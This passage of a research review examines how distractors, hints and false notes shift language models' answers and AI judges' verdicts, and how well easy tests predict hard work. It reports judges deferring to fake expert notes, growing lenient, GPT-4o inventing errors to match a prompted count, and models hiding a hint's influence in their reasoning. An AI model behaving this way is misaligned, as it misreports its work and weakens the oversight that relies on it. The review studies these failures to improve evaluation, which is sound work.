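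The small drops on long problems are misleading, because these problems contain fewer distractors. The researchers limited the total size of each problem, so a longer solution leaves less room for irrelevant material. In problems with 16 or more steps, the lightest of the three test versions adds no distractors, and the heaviest guarantees only two, compared with three to five in shorter problems.

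On the heaviest version alone, the model trained with many distractors solved 76.3% of the shorter problems and 14.6% of the longer ones. Distractors lowered its log-odds of a correct answer by 0.37 on both, although the longer problems probably had fewer distractors. The model therefore kept some resistance on longer problems, but it could rarely solve them with or without distractors. It is unclear how much of that resistance came from the training. Averaged over all three versions, distractors lowered accuracy on the longer problems by 1.3 points for this model and 3.9 points for the one trained without distractors, a difference that could be due to chance.

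### Search guided by a step-scoring model

Yang and colleagues gained more on long problems by changing how the model searches for a solution. They trained a scoring model on solutions in which a program had found the first mistake and marked that step and all later ones as wrong. During the search, the trained Llama model proposes several next steps, the scoring model rates them, and the search continues from only the best ones.

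The scoring model had also been trained only on problems with up to 15 steps, yet it raised accuracy on longer distracted problems by 2.6 to 6.3 points. The model trained with a medium number of distractors gained the most, rising from 7.2% to 13.5%, while the model trained with many distractors reached the highest accuracy, 24.2%. These results show modest transfer from shorter to longer problems. But the scoring model penalises wrong arithmetic as well as irrelevant quantities, so part of the gain may come from catching arithmetic errors rather than from resisting distraction.

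### Rewarding a model for finding the useful information

Lee and colleagues, whose NoisyBench tests had shown large losses from long distractors, also built a training set called NoisyInstruct. It takes questions from an NVIDIA collection that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation and other areas. Some questions come with a distractor, some with useful information that doesn't reveal the answer, some with both and some with neither.

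The researchers compared three ways of training on this material. In fine-tuning, the model imitates a prepared response that contains the useful information and the answer. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model writes its own responses and earns a reward when a judge model accepts the final answer. The researchers' own method adds a rationale-aware reward, which requires the model to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. The judge compares this text with the correct passage and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that quotes the distractor but guesses the right answer would earn only the outcome reward.

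The table shows average scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives, again as harmonic means.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale-aware rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the models losing earlier abilities. The outcome reward raised the average in eight combinations, but by less than one point in the largest model. Adding the rationale-aware reward gave the highest average in all nine. The most striking published gain, 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, seems to be an error. The eleven scores behind it average 44.6 instead of the printed 55.5, so the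 gain should be 25%.

The models' scores on clean tasks also rose, so they may have become more capable rather than less distractible. But the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell steadily during training with the rationale-aware reward, which is some direct evidence of less distraction. The gains also carried over to longer distractors, since the reinforcement learning used prompts of at most 4,096 tokens and most distractors in the test were much longer.

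The test used the same three kinds of distractor as the training, but from different sources. The researchers didn't sort the training questions by difficulty, so the test wasn't designed to be harder than the training. On AIME25 competition problems with hard negatives, the two smaller models improved considerably, from 14.4% to 25.5% and from 26.7% to 42.3%. Qwen3-30B, which was the best at these problems, went from 55.3% to 54.7% and didn't improve with the other distractors either.

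### More distractors than in training

In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested whether a model trained on problems with hardly any distractors can handle several. The training problems contained 0.21 distractors on average, and the test problems with distractors contained 2.7. Their Gemma 3 models turn a school arithmetic problem in Bangla into a graph that labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the relevant quantities. The models first imitated 3,000 graphs written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for valid graphs, graphs that the program could run and, most of all, correct answers.

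Training made the model with 12 billion parameters better at solving problems with more distractors, but left it about as distractible as before. Its accuracy with distractors rose from 47.7% to 64.0% on one test set and from 61.1% to 66.8% on the other. Accuracy without distractors rose too, so the drop caused by distractors hardly changed, from 12.7 to 14.4 points on the first set and from 13.1 to 12.0 on the second. The graph format seems to have reduced the drop more than training did. When the same model answered step by step in ordinary text, it lost 22.5 and 23.6 points, so asking for a graph nearly halved the drop before any training.

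### New layouts and new kinds of distractor

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to ignore leftover instructions in documents. They generated 2,000 training examples, each with the task and the text in the same message. The reward was the share of the benchmark's five criteria that an output met.

| Position of the main task | Pass rate before (%) | Pass rate after (%) |
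|---|---|---|
| Same message as the text | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| System prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 15.5%" is 15.5 percentage points and applies to the system prompt position. Averaged over the three positions, the trained model passed 69.3% of items, slightly more than the smallest Qwen3 model, which had been the best of the family without reasoning. Training can offset the decline that came with size. However, the researchers generated the training and test examples in the same way, from the same kinds of task and the same pool of fragments. The gains carried over to new positions of the main task, but they did not test harder tasks or new kinds of distractor.

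*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. In this study, one model was trained both to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite them. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. For each hint, it earns its success rate without the hint minus its success rate with the hint. A hint that lowers success from 90% to 40% therefore earns 0.5, but on a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time, no hint can earn more than 0.1. The training therefore gives the model less practice on problems it often gets wrong than on those it can usually solve.

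After this training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was less affected by other researchers' distractors, including some outside mathematics. The loss they caused fell from 9.39 to 4.91 on a test based on MMLU and from 19.03 to 16.21 on science questions. On school arithmetic with irrelevant sentences, the loss stayed at about 3. The training can therefore improve resistance to new kinds of distractor, but not equally on every test.

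The model also improved on difficult mathematics, including AIME and olympiad problems. Its average over seven such tests rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget. But Zhang and colleagues ran these tests only without distractors. The higher accuracy might keep some answers to hard problems correct despite a hint, as in the worked example with a constant shift, but it doesn't show that hints influence the model less on those problems.

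### From easy questions to an expert exam

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of transfer to harder tasks. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a hint. The researchers trained models on LogiQA and HellaSwag, two sets of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, using one kind of hint, an argument for a wrong option. They then tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which the models scored 11–13% without hints before this training.

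They compared two methods. In the older one, the model imitates the whole response it gave without the hint. In their own method, rate matching, the model answers each question 128 times with the hint and 128 times without it. Each answer given with the hint then earns

reward = −(p − q) · (T − p),

where p is the share of answers that choose the hinted option with the hint, q is the share without it, and T is 1 if this answer chooses the hinted option and 0 if not. If the hint raises the share from 5% to 40%, an answer that follows it earns −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. The correct answer plays no part in the reward.

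Both methods made Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b switch to the hinted option less often on the expert questions when the hint was the kind used in training. This shows that some resistance learned on easy questions carries over to much harder ones. With five new kinds of hint, both methods still helped Llama on average, but only rate matching helped gpt-oss-20b. Imitation made gpt-oss-20b more likely to follow a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

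It is unknown how much resistance is lost between easy and hard questions. Imitation produced smaller reductions than in earlier work by Chua and colleagues, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the gap in difficulty is why. They did not test this explanation by also measuring the same trained model on easy questions.

The trained models still got at least four in five expert questions wrong without hints, so they often resisted a wrong suggestion only to give a wrong answer of their own. Models trained by imitation also mentioned the hint less often in their reasoning when it did change their answer, which makes the influence harder for a user to notice.

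Consistency training can also make models ignore good advice. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of it on two small models, using new questions from the same test sets as the training. On questions that the models got wrong without help, training reduced the influence of a hint naming the correct option about as much as that of a hint naming another wrong option. Most of the versions also worked much less well when the hint, which came before the question in training, came after the answer options. The models seem to have learned to give less weight to a familiar kind of hint rather than to judge whether the hint is right.

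Ignoring correct hints is a greater disadvantage on hard tasks, where a model's own answer is more often wrong and a correct hint can help more. Rewarding correct answers may avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who trained models with hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the hint was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

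## What tests on easy tasks can say about checking hard work

People who use an AI model for difficult work can't check every answer, and many have another model do part of the checking. These AI judges grade essays, review code and decide whether an automated agent finished its task. They are most needed where nobody knows the right answer, but without an answer key, nobody can measure how accurate they are when given irrelevant context. Developers therefore test judges on tasks with known answers, which are often easier, and assume the results also apply to harder tasks.

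More capable models don't necessarily make checking easier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well models' explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models, greater size and post-training made answers much more accurate, but explanations became no more helpful, and sometimes less. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to detect solutions that reach a correct result through an illegitimate shortcut, and found that judges miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

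### How context changes a judge's verdict

To save money, companies often have an AI judge assess many items in one conversation, so each new item follows its verdicts on unrelated ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of this on twelve models, using yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged each item ten times with no history and ten times after each of several histories of 5 to 50 verdicts.

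The history changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of cases. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points on items where the model's ten original answers were fairly evenly split, and 4.1 points on items where all ten agreed. Measured as the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts (d), the effect was about twice as large on the split items (−0.36 versus −0.15).

A constant log-odds shift would produce this kind of difference, but ten runs are too few to show that the shift was constant. A model that answers "yes" ten times out of ten might have a true probability of 95% or 99.9%. A fall of 4 points is a log-odds shift of 0.6 from 95%, but 3.8 from 99.9%.

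The history probably made the judges more lenient, although Temkit describes the overall shift as a drift towards "no". Under the paper's own formula, a negative score after mostly negative verdicts means that the model said "no" less often than it did without them. In two models tested on code review, "yes" also became more likely as the first word after either kind of history.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, also found leniency when they asked three models to look for errors in correct mathematical solutions. The models' false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower when the conversation already contained an audit and repair of another solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. They had excluded two other models that hardly reacted to changes in framing, and one of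 those raised slightly more false alarms after the audit and repair.

A number in the prompt can distort a judge's report even more directly. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 essay passages. The prompt gave a false error count, either two above or two below the true number. GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors per passage with the higher count than with the lower one, or 82–94% of the four-error gap. In one passage with four real errors, GPT-4o reached the stated total of six by reporting one real error and inventing five. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they missed two to three errors per passage with either prompt.

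A user might know how many errors there are, so a stated number isn't clearly irrelevant, and these models may have trusted the prompt. But when the prompt gave the true number, their counts became far more accurate while their corrections hardly improved. Someone who looked only at the counts would wrongly conclude that the models had become better at finding errors.

### Confident and uncertain verdicts

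Temkit's results suggest that context affects uncertain verdicts most. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) could study this more precisely because they used typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They had eight of these models and seven ordinary language models compare pairs of answers, then added cues such as an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred the worse answer.

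For most cues, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they held with less than 60% confidence, and 3% of those they held with more than 90%. This fits the ceiling effect. With two options, a log-odds shift of 0.4 is enough to reverse a verdict held with 60% confidence, while reversing one held with 90% takes a shift of 2.2.

Two cues reversed even confident verdicts. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone may not explain the whole fall, because the better answers in this test differed from the worse ones mainly in clarity and coherence, which the rewriting may have damaged. Attaching an invented citation to the better answer had a similar effect on confident verdicts.

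Irrelevant cues may have a stronger effect and be harder to notice when a task has no answer key. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that cues such as an author's age or education shifted AI judges' verdicts by about 23% on average for creative writing and 18% for explanations of everyday questions. The cue appeared in only 2% of the judges' justifications for creative writing, compared with 10% for the explanations.

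### How little an easy test can predict

Even if distractors affected easy and hard questions equally, an easy test would give only a rough prediction. Suppose a judge gets 495 of 500 easy questions right without distractors (99%) and 485 of 500 different questions right with them (97%). The log-odds of a correct answer fall from 4.6 to 3.5, an estimated shift of 1.1. The standard error of this estimate depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers in the two conditions:

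√(1/495 + 1/5 + 1/485 + 1/15) = 0.52.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.1 to 2.1. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small numbers of errors, 5 and 15.

On a task where the judge has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly without distractors, a shift of 1.1 would reduce its accuracy to 33%. A shift of 0.1 would reduce it only to 58%, and a shift of 2.1 to 15%. The same test result is therefore compatible with a judge that distractors barely affect and with one that is usually wrong when they are present.

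Using the same 500 questions with and without distractors narrows the interval somewhat. In the best case, where adding distractors never turns a wrong answer from the judge into a right one, the interval is 0.4–1.8. The prediction for the harder task still ranges from 50% down to 19%.

### What the prediction takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the log-odds shift is the same on easy and hard questions. Guo and colleagues found a roughly constant mean shift for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, but most questions on a test with 99% clean accuracy fall outside that range. The shift on uncertain questions can also be larger than the test's average accuracy suggests. Suppose the judge always answers the same 96% of the questions correctly, with or without distractors, while its chance of answering each of the others correctly falls from 75% to 25%. Overall accuracy again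 falls from 99% to 97%, but the shift on those other questions is 2.2, twice the estimate. Real judges may resemble this example, since in 88% of the observations that Temkit sorted by certainty, the model had given the same answer every time without a history.

Some evidence supports a stable shift. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri turned on reasoning in a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters, its false alarm rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3%. The earlier audit reduced false alarms by 4.3 points with reasoning off and 1.3 points with it on, but the two effects are similar in log-odds, about 0.3 and 0.2.

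Other results vary much more. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools for checking an agent's work, such as running code, querying a database or searching the web. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Without the note, the judges were similarly accurate, at 70.5–76.3%. Notes that contradicted correct verdicts lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.7 by 29, which took Opus from the most accurate of the four judges to the least accurate.

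The shift also depended on the combination of judge and task:

| Judge and task | Clean accuracy (%) | With false notes (%) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web research | 71 | 51 | −0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software repairs | 79 | 77 | −0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120B, web research | 70 | 65 | −0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120B, software repairs | 71 | 46 | −1.09 |

Sonnet had also produced the software repairs, so its result on them may partly reflect a preference for its own work. That explanation doesn't apply to gpt-oss-120B, which was about equally accurate on both tasks without the notes. Yet the same kind of note shifted its log-odds five times as far on software repairs. Even two tasks of equal difficulty can therefore give very different results.

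Predicting distracted accuracy on a hard task also requires knowing the clean accuracy, which is unknown when there is no answer key. If clean accuracy could be anywhere between 40% and 80%, a shift of exactly 1.1 would leave distracted accuracy anywhere between 18% and 57%. A judge's confidence is an unreliable substitute for measured accuracy. One of the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right in only 67% of cases. Asking more judges may not help much, because their errors overlap. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

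Even the correct average accuracy isn't enough to predict how much a shift will lower it. A judge could average 60% because it has a 60% chance on every question, or because it nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong. A shift of 1.1 in log-odds would lower accuracy to 33% in the first case, but only to 58% if the judge had a 99% chance on three fifths of the questions and a 1.5% chance on the rest.

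The distractors in the test must also resemble those in real work. In a statistical analysis of how far the decision models' probabilities shifted, the type of cue explained 25% of the variation, while the choice of model explained 1.4%. The strength of a cue also matters. The expert's note in *Grounded but Not Immune* reversed 31% of correct verdicts on average across judges and tasks, compared with 11% for a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly". A test with mild remarks would therefore underestimate the effect of a confident but mistaken colleague.

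Finally, hard tasks usually lead to longer reasoning, which can change how much a distractor affects the answer. Claude Opus 4 lost accuracy on trivial counting questions only when it reasoned at length. Among the judges with tools, the two Claude models reversed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight models reversed them less often when they did. These correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.23, and the judges may have investigated for longer because the cases were harder.

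The Claude judges often had the evidence they needed. A panel of three models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge had reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. Opus was on the panel, so this classification isn't fully independent.

### Why resistance might carry over

A capable model might recognise irrelevant material in any task. If so, an easy test would measure that general ability, and its results would be more useful than these calculations suggest.

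The best support comes from position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 21%, both beyond what chance would explain. None of the five language-model judges from 2026 changed more than 6%. These judges were only 72–80% accurate on these questions, so high accuracy can't explain their resistance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts after a swap, with a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges.

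But resistance to one cue doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Emotional tone and fake citations affected the 2026 judges as strongly as they affected the older ones.

Easy tests may also be better at ranking judges than at predicting how much accuracy each will lose. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, a version with added biases. The judges' ranking was the same on both tests when only pairs that a judge got right whichever answer came first were counted. But their average accuracy losses ranged from 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on some other tests, yet it lost three times as much as Flash here.

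Mistakes in comparing texts of similar quality may matter little if the aim is to rank many texts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six small models to compare school texts and essays, presenting each pair in both orders. On one set of texts, Gemma-3-12B gave the same verdict both times for only 57% of the pairs that people had rated most alike, but for 96% of those rated furthest apart. Its ranking still agreed well with the teachers' (a correlation of 0.83), because mistakes about nearly equal texts hardly change a ranking. This is less reassuring for someone who needs the right verdict on one proof or code change.

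Users can also tell a judge to ignore outside opinions. With a one-line warning, the expert's note reversed 5% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But a note also corrected fewer of the wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. Training may also help, since resistance learned on easy questions partly carried over to an expert exam.

Tasks that are hard now will probably become easier as models improve, as school arithmetic did, and models' greater certainty may then keep distractors from changing their answers. But people are likely to move on to harder work, and results on the old tasks won't show how well a model handles distractors on the new ones.

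### Better tests

Tests can measure a shift in log-odds much more precisely with questions a model gets right about half the time than with questions it almost always gets right. With 500 questions per condition, the estimated shift is accurate to within about 0.26 if accuracy falls from 60% to 33%, but only to within about 1.0 if it falls from 99% to 97%. The easier test would need nearly 8,000 questions per condition to match the harder test's precision.

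Researchers could compare two models fairly by choosing different questions for each so that both have the same clean accuracy. The stronger model would get harder questions, so the ceiling effect couldn't make it look more resistant. The questions should also cover a range of difficulty, because results at a single level can't show whether the shift changes as questions get harder.

Researchers should not choose questions using the same answers they later count as clean accuracy. A model that misses a question by chance may get it right on the next run, which can look like an effect of the distractor. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting their runs without a hint into two halves when they estimated the average curve. Li and colleagues got different results depending on how the questions were chosen. On hard questions selected because at least one of the tested judges had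 missed them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at noticing omissions. On a separate set built without using the judges' errors, Sonnet was 3 points ahead, a difference well within the range of chance.

Repeated sampling helps distinguish an uncertain answer from a settled one. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a distractor can shift its probabilities without changing any verdict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore took eight random samples for each solution. More samples make the estimate for each question more precise, but a varied set of questions is still needed because the same distractor can affect two questions very differently.

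The tasks should be hard for the judge but have answers that researchers can check in another way. For example, a program can test a software repair or inspect a finished database, while the judge must decide without seeing the result. The test should include both correct and faulty work, because with only correct work, a judge that had merely become more lenient would seem to have better judgment. In the first wording that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested, the earlier audit reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 6.5 points, but it also reduced detection of real errors by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The researchers found that the models had clearly become less ready to report an error, but they found no clear improvement in the models' ability to tell correct work from faulty work.

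Before relying on a prediction about work that nobody can check, researchers could test it on the hardest tasks they can check. They would estimate the shift caused by irrelevant context on easier tasks, use it to predict accuracy with irrelevant context on the harder ones, and then measure that accuracy. If the prediction failed, they would have little reason to trust it on even harder work that has no answer key.
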